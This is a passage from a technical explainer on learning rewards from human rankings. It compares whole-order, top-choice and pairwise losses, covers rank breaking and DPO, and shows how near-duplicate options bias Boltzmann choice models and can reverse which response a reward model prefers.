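- top choice: log(exp(r(x₁)) + … + exp(r(xₖ))) − r(x₁)
- pairs: Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(xᵢ) − r(xⱼ)))), summing over all i < j.

The whole-order loss is the negative logarithm of the Plackett–Luce probability, and the top-choice loss is its first term. The pair loss adds up the Bradley–Terry loss over all k(k − 1)/2 pairs. All three require computing each response's reward only once, so they take about the same amount of compute when the reward model is large.

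### One ranking of four

The four options from the earlier example have weights 9, 6, 2 and 1, and therefore rewards of 2.20, 1.79, 0.69 and 0. If a person ranks them A, B, C, D, the whole order has probability 9/18 × 6/9 × 2/3 = 0.222 and a loss of 1.50. The top choice, A, has probability 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. Among the six pairs, A beats B, C and D with probabilities 0.600, 0.818 and 0.900, B beats C and D with probabilities 0.750 and 0.857, and C beats D with probability 0.667. The product of these six probabilities is 0.189, so the pair loss is 1.66.

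The direction in which each loss moves the rewards matters more than the sizes of these numbers. The table gives the slope of each loss with its sign reversed, so a positive number means training on this ranking raises the reward.

| Option | Whole order | Top choice | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.68 |
| B | 0.00 | −0.33 | −0.01 |
| C | 0.00 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| D | −0.50 | −0.06 | −0.58 |

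The top-choice loss lowers B's reward more than C's or D's, although the person ranked B second. It lowers each losing option's reward in proportion to that option's predicted chance of winning, and B had the highest chance of the three. The whole-order loss also lowers B's reward by 0.33 at the first pick, but raises it by 0.33 at the second, when B beats C and D. The top-choice loss barely lowers D's reward, because the model had already given D little chance of winning. Only the other two losses use the fact that D came last.

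### Implied pairs are not separate observations

The pair loss treats the six comparisons in a ranking of four options as independent. They can't be, because anyone who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. Six independent comparisons can come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of these are rankings, and the other 40 contain a cycle. The product of the six pairwise probabilities is therefore not the probability of the ranking.

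When all options have equal rewards, a short calculation shows that a ranking of four, which implies six overlapping pairs, determines the reward gaps only as precisely as 3.8 separate comparisons would. A ranking of nine implies 36 pairs but is only as precise as 12.3 separate comparisons.

The overlap doesn't bias the estimate in this case, but it makes the estimate look more certain than it is. If a researcher computes error bars as though the pairs were independent, the true variance is (k + 1)/3 times the reported one, or 1.7 times for rankings of four options and 3.3 times for rankings of nine. A Bayesian learner that multiplies its prior by all the pairwise probabilities becomes overconfident for the same reason.

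### Whole order against pairs when the model is true

For InstructGPT, a 2022 language model and forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had people rank several responses to each prompt and fitted the reward with the pair loss. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analysed the drawbacks of using the pair loss in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*.

They assume that people rank exactly as the Plackett–Luce model predicts and that the reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features. The linear assumption is a simplification for InstructGPT, whose developers also trained the features, but it fits some later work better. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had language models score responses on a rubric of behaviours, such as overstating certainty, and rank the same responses. They then fitted a reward as a weighted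 sum of the rubric scores.

Under these assumptions, Zhu and colleagues prove that the estimates from both losses converge to the true weights as the number of rankings n grows, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They measure the error only along directions in which the compared responses differ, since rankings carry no information about a feature that all the responses share. Their error bound for the whole-order loss grows with the square of k, while the bound for the pair loss does not. They attribute this apparent advantage of pairs to a loose proof. For large n the whole-order estimate has the smaller variance, as maximum likelihood generally does when its model is true.

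In their simulations, Zhu and colleagues drew three features and their weights at random and generated between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine responses. Both estimates converged, but the whole-order estimate had the smaller error, and the gap was wider for nine responses than for four.

The calculation for equal rewards shows roughly how large this gap is. To reach the same precision as the whole-order loss, the pair loss needs about 6 percent more rankings of four options, or 14 percent more rankings of nine. The top-choice loss needs 2.6 times as many rankings of four and 6.9 times as many rankings of nine. If the model is true, discarding everything below first place therefore loses far more precision than splitting the ranking into pairs.

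An accurate loss doesn't guarantee good decisions. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which the one with the highest estimated reward has a true reward at least 0.1 below the best on average, however many comparisons the developer collects. This happens because some responses rarely appear in the data and their rewards remain uncertain. To remedy this, they use a pessimistic estimate that marks down such responses.

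### Which pairs a researcher can keep

Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking*, call splitting rankings into pairs "rank breaking". They describe it as counting how often pairs of options occupy particular positions, such as first and second place, and value it mainly for speed. A researcher need not keep every pair, but some selections make the estimator inconsistent, meaning that the estimated rewards don't approach the true values as the data grow.

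*Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) restates a condition that Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved for the Plackett–Luce model. If the researcher compares the option in a given position with any option ranked below it, she must compare it with all of them. The table uses the three options with weights 4, 2 and 1 to show what happens when this condition is not met. It gives the odds that each selection of pairs produces from an unlimited number of rankings.

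| Pairs kept from each ranking | A against B | B against C | A against C | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | yes |
| First against each of the others | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | yes |
| Second against third | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | yes |
| First against second | 1.67 | 1.20 | 2.00 | no |
| First against third | 3.33 | 2.40 | 8.00 | no |
| Each of the others against third | 2.73 | 2.13 | 5.82 | no |

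Keeping only the top two understates the gap between A and B. When B comes first, A comes second with probability 4/5, but when A comes first, B comes second with probability only 2/3. The top-two pairs therefore include a larger share of B's wins over A than of A's wins over B. Keeping only the best and the worst exaggerates every gap.

The error cannot be detected from the selected pairs, because the odds in each row satisfy the product rule and so a Bradley–Terry model fits them perfectly. For the top two, the fitted weights are 10, 6 and 5 instead of 4, 2 and 1.

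The condition also limits what a researcher can do with incomplete rankings. Suppose people name only the worst of three options. Each answer implies that the other two are better, and using both comparisons produces the last row of the table. Khetan and Oh show which comparisons remain safe in general. If the data place every other option either above or below a given option, the researcher can compare that option with all those below it, giving each comparison the same weight. If someone names ten favourites in no particular order and then an eleventh, the researcher can compare the eleventh with everything below it, but has to drop the comparisons between the ten favourites and the rest.

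Breaking saves a lot of computation here. The likelihood of such an answer, written out directly, sums over all 10! (about 3.6 million) orders of the ten favourites. Khetan and Oh find that when the data identify only the option in position p, breaking cuts computation by a factor of (p − 1)! and raises the error by a factor of about p, ignoring logarithmic terms. For complete rankings and ordered lists of favourites, the full likelihood is easy to compute, so breaking saves nothing.

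Much of the precision that pairs lose comes from weighting them all equally. In a ranking of four, the first choice is compared with three lower options, the second with two and the third with one, so equal weights count the first pick three times as heavily as the third. Khetan and Oh divide each comparison's weight by the number of options below the higher-ranked one, so that each pick counts the same in total. In simulations with 1,024 options, where each person saw 128 and ranked their favourites, this weighting was as accurate as the full likelihood and more accurate than equal weights. For rankings of four with equal rewards, it roughly halves the loss of precision, from 6 to 3 percent.

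Khetan and Oh also fitted the same number of pairs chosen at random, which is an inconsistent selection, and the error stopped falling as they added data. But they point out that an inconsistent estimator can have a smaller error than a consistent one in small samples because its variance is lower.

### Training a language model directly on rankings

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, dispenses with the separate reward model. It expresses the reward of a response x through the language model itself:

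r(x) = b · log(π(x)/π₀(x)) + c.

Here π(x) is the probability the model in training gives to the response, π₀(x) is the probability the original model gives to it, b is a positive constant, and c depends only on the prompt. Because c cancels from all three losses, any of them can train the model directly. The Plackett–Luce form of DPO, which is ordinary DPO when there are two responses, gives each response the weight (π(x)/π₀(x))^b and then applies the usual formula to the whole ranking or to the top choice.

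In *STAIF*, Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use the top-choice form to teach models to follow instructions with many requirements. They built about 31,000 instructions, each with one response that meets all the requirements and three that don't. They produced the bad responses by dropping half of the subjective requirements (such as an encouraging tone), dropping all of them, or reversing them. The bad responses have no order among themselves, so a top choice describes the data better than a full ranking would.

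They compared training on one bad response with training on all three, using one model with seven billion parameters and another with eight billion. The table shows the percentage of prompts in two instruction-following tests for which a model met every requirement under strict checking.

| Model and test | One bad response | Three bad responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 76.3 | 79.4 |
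| Qwen2.5-7B, IFBench | 34.0 | 38.4 |
| Tulu3-8B, IFEval | 76.5 | 80.1 |
| Tulu3-8B, IFBench | 31.6 | 35.0 |

A further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for passing automatic checks, raised all these scores, and gains of 2 to 3 points remained. Hong and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but the three-response version did better on every measure they report. But the comparison can't show that the top-choice loss is better than the pair loss, because the three-response version also trained on more text. A fair test would give both losses the same four responses, with the pair loss comparing the good one with each bad one.

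### Rankings of robot images

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) reports a robotics experiment that does hold the data fixed. The experiment trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that can interpret images, replaced human raters and ranked sets of three, four or five camera images by how close the task was to completion, so each option was a single moment rather than a whole trajectory. After a warm-up, each of 182 training rounds added four rankings, and the reward model learned from them with either the whole-order loss or the pair loss.

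The table gives final success rates in percent, averaged over five runs. The rate for the whole-order loss is before the slash, and the rate for the pair loss is after it.

| Images per ranking | Drawer | Door | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74 / 83 | 40 / 44 | 22 / 36 |
| 4 | 86 / 84 | 48 / 52 | 41 / 45 |
| 5 | 81 / 89 | 54 / 47 | 26 / 7 |

The pair loss did better in six of the nine comparisons and averaged 54 percent, against 52 percent for the whole order. The only difference that looked significant was a 19-point lead for the whole order on the button with five images (p = 0.045), and correcting for nine comparisons raised that p-value to 0.405. Katkuri and colleagues still treat this result as evidence that keeping the whole order can help, but five runs are too few to support that. Some standard errors exceeded 20 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference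 in either direction.

Longer rankings didn't bring a clear gain either. Another version of the experiment used four separate comparisons of two images per round and averaged 55 percent over the three tasks. The rankings implied 12 to 40 pairs per round from the same number of queries. The extra pairs should have helped if they were informative and accurate, but the images came at random from everything the robot had done, and many may have been hard to tell apart.

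According to Katkuri and colleagues, Lee, Yi and Oh prove that under the Plackett–Luce model a learner can need fewer queries as rankings get longer, if it chooses informative options to rank. In their experiments, however, splitting the rankings into pairs ran faster and performed better. The proof that the whole-order loss is efficient assumes a large sample and a correct model, and neither assumption need hold for a neural network trained on a few hundred rankings.

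Katkuri and colleagues also cite Xu and Kankanhalli, who show that the Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models both become fragile when preferences are nearly certain, though Plackett–Luce is less fragile. If people prefer A to B 99 percent of the time, and C to B equally often, the Bradley–Terry model predicts an even split between A and C. If the figure for A rises to 99.9 percent, the model predicts that people will prefer A to C 91 percent of the time. A tiny change in how often two good responses beat a bad one can therefore change how a reward model ranks the good ones.

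### When the three losses disagree

If the Plackett–Luce model is true, all three losses converge to the same rewards as the data grows, and the choice between them affects only how much data a developer needs. If the model is false, they generally converge to different rewards, and more data doesn't remove the difference.

The three losses give different weights to the divisive dish X from the previous section, which half the people put first and the other half last. As before, the pair loss gives X the same weight as each of the other two dishes, Y and Z, and the top-choice loss gives it twice the weight of either. With unlimited rankings, the whole-order loss gives X a weight of w ≈ 0.78 if Y and Z each have weight 1, where w is the positive solution of 2w² + w − 2 = 0.

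| Loss | Reward of X minus reward of Y or Z |
|---|---|
| Top choice | +0.69 |
| Pairs | 0.00 |
| Whole order | −0.25 |

The whole-order loss puts X below the others because X is passed over twice in half the rankings, once for first place and once for second, and the fitted weight has to account for both. A caterer who serves everyone the dish with the highest reward would therefore serve X under the top-choice loss and another dish under the whole-order loss, although both rewards come from the same rankings.

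## Why Boltzmann choice goes wrong with near-duplicate options

Fixed weights fail for the divisive dish because people disagree about it. Near-duplicates cause trouble even for one person with steady tastes, as the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in his 1960 review of Luce's book. According to *Debreu's choice model* (Blavatskyy, 2024), the options in his example were a Debussy quartet, Beethoven's eighth symphony, and the same symphony with a different conductor.

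Suppose a listener picks a Beethoven concert over a Debussy concert 60 percent of the time and doesn't care who conducts. Adding a second Beethoven concert with a different conductor gives her no new reason to hear Beethoven, so we would expect her to still choose Debussy 40 percent of the time. But Luce's rule gives each Beethoven concert a weight of 3 and Debussy a weight of 2, so it predicts that she will choose Debussy only 2/8, or 25 percent, of the time.

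| Concert | Two concerts on offer | Three on offer, if the conductor doesn't matter | Three on offer, Luce's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debussy | 40% | 40% | 25% |
| Beethoven, first conductor | 60% | 30% | 37.5% |
| Beethoven, second conductor | – | 30% | 37.5% |

Kohli and Jedidi also point out that if the conductor doesn't matter, Debussy becomes the most popular single concert, although the listener prefers Beethoven in any two-way choice. Luce's rule can't produce this reversal, because the option with the higher weight is more likely to be chosen from any set that contains both. Kohli and Jedidi cite several experiments, mostly from the 1960s, in which people's choices did reverse in this way.

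Later writers used public transport as the example. In Rodríguez's lecture notes, people can take a train, a red bus or a blue bus, and half take the train. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) suppose that people split evenly between any two of the three vehicles. The numbers are then the same as for "dog", "cat" and "feline". Luce's rule gives each vehicle a probability of one third, but travellers who ignore the colour of a bus would take the train half the time and each bus a quarter of the time.

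### Copies act as a bonus in reward

Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability of taking some bus is the sum of the probabilities of the individual buses. For n buses with the same reward r, the exponentials add up to

n · exp(r/T) = exp((r + T log n)/T).

The n buses therefore act exactly like one bus whose reward is higher by T log n. At a temperature of 1, this bonus is the natural logarithm of n (ln n). The table shows its effect when the train and the buses are equally good.

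| Buses | Bonus | Share of the train |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 33.3% |
| 3 | 1.10 | 25.0% |
| 10 | 2.30 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 4.61 | 1.0% |

Enough copies of an option can make up for any defect. If the bus is worse than the train by three units of reward, the rule predicts that people will take a single bus 5 percent of the time, but that most people will go by bus if there are 21 such buses. The bonus from copies is proportional to the temperature, so the rule predicts that the number of copies sways careless choosers more than careful ones.

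Near-duplicates can raise a group's total probability even when their rewards differ. McFadden considers travellers who choose a mode of transport and a destination together, and obtains the probability of each mode by summing over destinations. In general, at a temperature of 1, a group of n options acts like a single option with reward log Σ exp(r). This reward is between the best member's reward and that reward plus log n. If three paths on the right of an obstacle have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, the group's reward is 2.00. This is 1.00 more than the best path's reward, only slightly less than the 1.10 increase for three identical paths.

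### Where the contradiction comes from

The objection shows that three premises cannot all be true:

1. The buses differ in nothing the traveller cares about, so she sometimes takes each of them when both run.
2. Adding a bus that offers her nothing new doesn't change how often she takes the train.
3. IIA holds.

Suppose she takes the train with probability p when only the red bus runs, where p is strictly between 0 and 1. By the second premise, she still takes the train with probability p when the blue bus is added. IIA fixes the odds between the red bus and the train, so she still takes the red bus with probability 1 − p. These two probabilities add up to one, so she takes the blue bus with probability zero, which contradicts the first premise.

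Blavatskyy's model gives up IIA. Two-way choices still fit fixed weights, but three-way choices follow a different formula. If the two buses have equal weights and the train's weight differs from theirs, the train keeps its two-way share and the buses split the rest. However, the formula uses only the weights, so a bicycle exactly as popular as the red bus would affect the train's share just as a blue bus would, although few people would call a bicycle a copy of a bus. The weights measure how good the options are, but correcting for duplicates also requires a measure of how similar they are.

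Someone who wants to keep the Boltzmann rule can instead try to change the list of options, defend the bonus, or give the options unequal weights from the start.

### Merging duplicates before applying the rule

If the buses are the same to the traveller, the engineer can list them as one option, "bus", and apply the Boltzmann rule to the shorter list. This works for exact copies, but with near-duplicates the engineer has to decide how similar two options must be to count as one.

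If 21 paths lie in a row, each 5 centimetres from the next, a walker may regard any two neighbours as the same path but still care which of the outermost paths she takes, since those are a metre apart. If the engineer merges every pair of neighbours, all 21 become one option. A strict cutoff also makes the predicted probabilities jump. If the engineer merges paths within 10 centimetres of each other, two paths on the right that are 9 centimetres apart count as one option, and a third, equally good path on the left has a probability of one half. If one of the right-hand paths then moves 2 centimetres away from the other, the pair splits into two options and the left path's probability drops to one third, though no walker would react so strongly to so small a change.

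Written responses have the same problem. Xu and colleagues observe that any message can have near-equivalents, so a developer would have to sort an enormous number of texts into groups with no clear boundaries.

Economists routinely merge options. Sales data may list all beef under one heading, although cuts differ in price and quality, and a study of breakfast cereals may treat every other breakfast as a single outside option. *Random Utility with Aggregation* (Liao, Saito and Sandroni, 2026) shows that either of two conditions ensures that choices among the merged options still fit a random utility model. One is that every consumer ranks the options under a heading next to each other, as voters do with clones. The other is that the mix of options under a heading stays the same whatever else is on the menu.

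Suppose cereals X and Y each have a weight of 1. Towns that sell X offer only one other breakfast, an omelette with weight 1. Towns that sell Y offer the omelette and also pancakes with weight 1. X gets half of the choices in its towns, and Y gets a third in its towns. A researcher who merges omelettes and pancakes into "other" will conclude that X is twice as good as Y. In simulations where the true choices followed the Boltzmann rule, Liao and colleagues found that such errors sometimes reversed the order of two options.

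Merging can also create apparent violations of regularity. Liao and colleagues give the example of a premium cereal sold mainly in rich areas, where the other breakfasts may also be better. The outside option, such as an omelette, could then be more popular where the premium cereal is sold, even though the cereal's availability doesn't make any individual want an omelette more.

### When copies should count

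The bonus is sometimes correct. Suppose a traveller takes whichever vehicle arrives first, and the train and the red bus arrive after independent exponential waiting times with the same average, so each arrives first half the time. If the blue bus runs on its own independent timetable with the same average wait, the chance that a bus arrives before the train rises to two thirds. This is the race between alarm clocks from earlier, and the Boltzmann rule describes it exactly. But if the blue bus always follows right behind the red one, the train still arrives first half the time.

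The two cases differ in whether the second bus adds a new chance of winning, which in a random utility model means having its own noise term. The colour and comfort of the buses are the same in both.

An engineer often can't use the recorded features to tell these cases apart. Suppose a buyer chooses between one flat in the north of a city and three in the south, and all four have the same size and price in the data. If her decision depends on the light or the neighbours, which vary independently from flat to flat, the three southern flats give her three chances to find one she loves, and the bonus of log 3 is right. If it depends on the district, she values the three southern flats alike, and the bonus is wrong. Most buyers probably care about both the district and the individual flat.

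Neighbouring paths around an obstacle are more like flats whose buyer cares about the district.

### Giving the options unequal starting weights

The Boltzmann rule counts each listed option once. One could instead give each option x a starting weight m(x), known as a reference measure, and use

P(x | S) = m(x) exp(r(x)) / Σ m(y) exp(r(y))

at a temperature of 1. If the rewards are equal, the train has a starting weight of 1 and each bus has a half, the train gets half of the choices and each bus a quarter, as it should.

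The maximum-entropy argument from the first section doesn't rule this out. Entropy treats all listed options alike, so a bus listed twice counts twice. If we instead look for the distribution closest to m in relative entropy, the same derivation gives the weighted formula, but it doesn't tell us how to choose m.

A fixed reference measure also fails when the set of options changes. On days when the blue bus doesn't run, the starting weights are 1 for the train and a half for the red bus, so the formula predicts that two thirds of travellers will take the train. This failure is unavoidable because a fixed m(x) only adds log m(x) to the reward. The model still has one weight per option, so by Luce's theorem it satisfies IIA. It can predict both cases correctly only if the red bus's starting weight depends on whether the blue bus is running. LESS, the model of Bobu and colleagues, recomputes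 such weights for each set based on how similar the options are.

### Paths form a continuum

Engineers took the Boltzmann rule for whole paths from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. The method finds the distribution over paths that has the highest entropy while matching the average features of the demonstrated paths. This is again a Boltzmann distribution, with a weighted sum of the features as the reward. Bobu and colleagues list later uses of Boltzmann models in mobile robots, autonomous cars and robot arms.

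Because the rule applies to whole paths, it counts them, and real movements make this counting hard to interpret. Bobu and colleagues point out that the paths open to a robot arm or a walker form a continuum, with no separate options to count. The rule then gives a probability density,

p(ξ) = exp(r(ξ)) / ∫ exp(r(ξ′)) dξ′,

where ξ is a path and the integral runs over all possible paths. The symbol dξ′ hides a reference measure, because its meaning depends on how the engineer describes a path in numbers.

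Suppose a person stands one metre from a line she has to cross, with a thin post on the line straight ahead of her. The gap to the left of the post is one metre wide, and the gap to the right is three. She can walk straight to any point in either gap, and all these paths are equally good. If we describe each path by the point where it crosses the line, Boltzmann choice predicts that she will pass on the right 75 percent of the time. If we describe it by the angle at which she sets off, the left gap covers 45 degrees and the right gap about 72, and the prediction is 61 percent, even though the paths and rewards are the same.

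Once the engineer has settled on a description, some features will belong to many paths and others to few. Let ρ(φ) be the density of available paths with feature vector φ. The probability of seeing a path with these features is then proportional to

ρ(φ) exp(r(φ)) = exp(r(φ) + log ρ(φ)).

The term log ρ(φ) is the continuous version of the log n bonus, and it acts as a hidden reward for paths that resemble many other available paths. According to Bobu and colleagues, paths near an arm's joint limits, or through a narrow gap between two obstacles, have few similar alternatives. The Boltzmann rule therefore predicts that people will seldom take them, even when they are as good as any other path.

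An engineer can change this hidden reward without noticing. Suppose a planning program lists ten equally good paths on each side of an obstacle and predicts an even split. If the engineer doubles the resolution on the right, the program lists twenty paths there and predicts that people will go right 67 percent of the time. Doubling the resolution on both sides would keep the split even, just as copying every drink changed nothing in Yellott's example.

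### What a demonstration teaches

The same bonus distorts learning. Suppose the reward is θ · φ(ξ), a weighted sum of features with unknown weights θ. At a temperature of 1, the log-probability of a demonstrated path d is

θ · φ(d) − log Σ exp(θ · φ(ξ)),

where the sum runs over all paths the engineer lists. The slope of the first term with respect to θ is φ(d). The slope of the second is the average of φ(ξ), with each path weighted by its Boltzmann probability. The slope of the whole expression is therefore

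φ(d) − E[φ],

the demonstrated features minus the features the model expects. A demonstration moves the weights only as far as it departs from this expectation. With many demonstrations, the estimate settles where the two averages agree, which is the matching condition of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

Adding paths to one region pulls the expected features towards that region. A demonstration there is then close to the expected features and barely changes the weights, while a demonstration elsewhere is far from them and changes the weights a lot. Bobu and colleagues call these effects under-learning and over-learning, respectively.

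In the obstacle example, suppose the only feature is 1 for paths on the right and 0 for the single path on the left. A learner starts out thinking the person is equally likely to prefer the right (a weight of +1) or the left (a weight of −1), then sees one demonstration. The table shows the slope at a weight of zero and, after the slash, the learner's updated probability that the person prefers the side she took.

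| Paths on the right | After a demonstration on the right | After a demonstration on the left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.50 / 73% | −0.50 / 73% |
| 3 | +0.25 / 63% | −0.75 / 81% |
| 30 | +0.03 / 52% | −0.97 / 87% |

With 30 paths on the right, the model predicts that almost everyone will go right whatever they prefer, so the learner infers almost nothing from seeing someone do so. This would be sound reasoning if the 30 paths were independent chances, but if the person simply chose a side, each demonstration should have moved the learner's belief to 73 percent.

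More data won't remove the error. If people go right half the time when there are three paths on the right and one on the left, the maximum-likelihood weight on going right is −log 3, or about −1.10, which exactly cancels the hidden bonus from the extra paths. In another room with one path on each side, there is no bonus, so the same weight leads the model to predict that people will go left 75 percent of the time.

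When demonstrations conflict, those in sparse regions of feature space have the most influence on what a Boltzmann learner infers. Bobu and colleagues illustrate this with simulated demonstrations in a grid world with two obstacles. Two of the demonstrated paths went fairly close to the lower obstacle and lay in a denser region, while the others stayed away from both obstacles and lay in a sparse one. The learner practically ignored the two closer paths and concluded with high confidence that the person wanted to avoid both obstacles. This happened to be correct, but if the two closer paths had been in the sparse region, the learner could have been just as confident of the wrong preference.

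For a real robot arm, density also varies by chance, because the engineer replaces the full set of paths with a random sample. If a space has equally many paths on the left and right, a sample of ten splits five to five about a quarter of the time. A split of seven to three gives the larger side a bonus of log(7/3), or 0.85. Bobu and colleagues ran the Boltzmann learner on the same human demonstration with two different samples of 100 paths. The same weights came out most probable both times, but the learner was much more confident with one sample than with the other.

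## How duplicates distort rewards learned from larger choice sets

Near-duplicates distort rewards learned from demonstrations and from choice sets of only three or four options. Language models readily produce near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few substantive answers, each worded in many ways. The number of wordings of an answer in a choice set depends as much on how the developer samples and filters responses as on what people prefer.

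### Two types of people and three responses

Xu and colleagues study this with a "dichotomy model", which generalises their example of dog and cat lovers. Responses fall into two categories and people into two types. Each type prefers one category and is indifferent between the responses within a category.

Suppose that 60 percent of people prefer the first category and 40 percent the second. Everyone chooses from the same three responses: A1 and A2 from the first category, and B from the second. The majority splits evenly between A1 and A2, so each gets 30 percent of the choices, while B gets 40 percent. The top-choice loss can match these shares exactly by giving B 4/3 of the weight of A1 or A2. This makes B's reward higher than that of A1 or A2 by log(4/3), or about 0.29.

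If people compare two responses at a time, 60 percent prefer A1 to B, and 60 percent prefer A2 to B. The pair loss therefore gives B 2/3 of the weight of A1 or A2, which makes its reward lower by 0.41. A developer who wants the response that most people prefer can find it by training on these pairs, but not by training on the same people's top choices among the same responses.

The cause is the same vote splitting that makes plurality voting fail with clones. A single listener who wants Beethoven on 60 percent of evenings and doesn't care about the conductor produces the same numbers as two groups of people.

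### Whole rankings err in the other direction

Xu and colleagues don't analyse full rankings, but we can apply the whole-order loss to the same three responses. Suppose each person puts the responses she likes at the top and breaks ties at random. Then B comes last in 60 percent of the rankings and first in the other 40 percent.

Let A1 and A2 have weight 1 and B weight w. In a ranking that ends with B, the first pick has probability 1/(2 + w) and the second 1/(1 + w). In a ranking that begins with B, the two probabilities are w/(2 + w) and 1/2. Leaving out a constant, the average log-probability of a ranking is

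0.4 log w − log(2 + w) − 0.6 log(1 + w).

The slope of the whole-order loss is zero when 1.2w² + w − 0.8 = 0, and the positive solution is w = 1/2. B therefore gets too little weight under this loss and too much under the top-choice loss.

The second pick causes this reversal, as it did for the divisive dish X, where the other two dishes were effectively duplicates. Everyone who picks A1 or A2 first belongs to the majority, so they always pick the other duplicate over B second. The Plackett–Luce model treats this second pick as a new choice by someone who might have preferred B, so it counts the majority's taste twice. If the model were fitted to the second picks alone, B's weight would fall to zero. At w = 1/2 the two effects cancel, because the first pick pushes B's reward up with a slope of 0.20 and the second pushes it down by the same amount.

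More copies make both errors worse. The table shows B's weight relative to each copy of the majority's response when 60 percent of people prefer the copies.

| Copies of the majority's response | Top choice | Pairs | Whole order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 6.67 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

The whole-order loss ranks the responses in this table correctly, but it can also pick the wrong winner. With two copies of A, it ranks both copies above B when more than 44.4 percent of people prefer them to B. If 45 percent prefer A1 and A2 and 55 percent prefer B, B gets the lowest reward. The top-choice loss ranks the copies above B only if more than 66.7 percent of people prefer them.

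The pair loss gets every row right because with only two categories the pairwise odds fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. But *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that, in general, near-duplicates can change rewards learned from pairs too.

### When the minority's responses get the higher reward

In practice the mix of responses varies from one choice set to the next. Xu and colleagues suppose that the original language model draws each of the k responses in a set independently, and that each one belongs to the majority's category with probability ζ. If p is the share of people who prefer that category, they prove that with enough data the minority's category gets the higher reward whenever

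p < F(ζ), where F(ζ) = (ζ − ζᵏ) / (1 − ζᵏ − (1 − ζ)ᵏ).

F(ζ) is the average share of majority-type responses in mixed sets, which contain both categories. Sets with only one category don't help compare the two. If both categories had equal rewards, the Boltzmann rule would predict that people choose majority-type responses from mixed sets a fraction F(ζ) of the time. They instead choose them a fraction p of the time, because every person finds something she likes in a mixed set and the number of copies doesn't matter to her. When p is below F(ζ), people choose majority-type responses less often than equal rewards would predict, so the fit lowers the reward of those responses.

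Suppose 80 percent of the sampled responses are of the type the majority prefers. The table shows how large the majority must be for that type to get the higher reward.

| Responses per set | Threshold F(0.8) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.70 |
| Very many | 0.80 |

With pairs, any majority is enough because the threshold is one half however the developer samples the responses, but with larger sets the threshold rises with the share of responses that the majority likes. A language model that usually produces what most people want is therefore more prone to this error than one that produces both categories equally often, for which the threshold is one half at every set size.

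Because of this error, the final training step can completely reverse the model's behaviour. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, 60 percent of people preferred the first category, and the original model produced it 80 percent of the time. The model consistently produced the first category after training on pairs, but after training on larger sets it consistently produced the second, which only 40 percent of people preferred. Xu and colleagues prove the same result for DPO, which has the same optimum as fitting a reward model and then optimising it.

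The theorem doesn't apply to sets of three in these simulations, because the majority of 0.60 equals the threshold. With unlimited data, both categories would get the same reward. Sets of four clearly meet the theorem's condition, and the fit gives a minority-type response about 1.35 times the weight of a majority-type one.

The reversal is complete only because the penalty for departing from the original model eventually stops mattering in the final step. In the set-up of Xu and colleagues, the reward term grows with the number of recorded choices while the penalty stays fixed, so s in the formula from the first section grows without limit. With a fixed s, the damage can be much smaller. If the learned gap is log(4/3) in B's favour and the original model produces the majority's category 80 percent of the time, that share falls to 75 percent at s = 1 and to 18 percent at s = 10.

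### An experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the error appears in a real reward model. They used a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", and sampled 200 answers each from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 100 for training and validation and 100 for testing. GPT-3.5 usually gave a short answer, while GPT-4 added some information about Oppenheimer.

They used these to build two training sets of 800 queries. In one, each query had one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer. In the other, each had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. The researchers also used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators, the people who judge responses. For each query, they asked it to choose as someone who wanted a concise answer, with probability 0.3, or as someone who wanted to learn more, with probability 0.7. In both training sets, the simulated annotators picked a GPT-4 answer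 about 70 percent of the time.

The reward model was a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with an added output layer, and it learned from the top choices with the Boltzmann rule. The researchers tested it on 1,000 pairs with one answer from each source and averaged the results over three runs. The model agreed with the annotators' choice in about 70 percent of tests after training on pairs, but in less than 50 percent, worse than guessing, after training on sets of four.

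A reward model that always ranked the GPT-4 answer higher would score about 70 percent here, and one that always ranked the GPT-3.5 answer higher would score about 30 percent. The model trained on pairs almost always gave the higher reward to the GPT-4 answer, while the model trained on sets of four tended to give it to the GPT-3.5 answer.

A short calculation predicts this result. In the sets of four, the GPT-3.5 answer gets 30 percent of the choices, and the three GPT-4 answers share the other 70 percent, or 23.3 percent each. The fit therefore gives the GPT-3.5 answer 9/7 the weight of a GPT-4 answer and predicts that people will prefer it in 56 percent of pairs, but the true figure is 30 percent. With one GPT-3.5 answer against three GPT-4 answers, the fit ranks GPT-3.5 higher whenever annotators pick GPT-4 less than 75 percent of the time. At 80 percent, the fit would understate GPT-4's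 lead but keep the order right.

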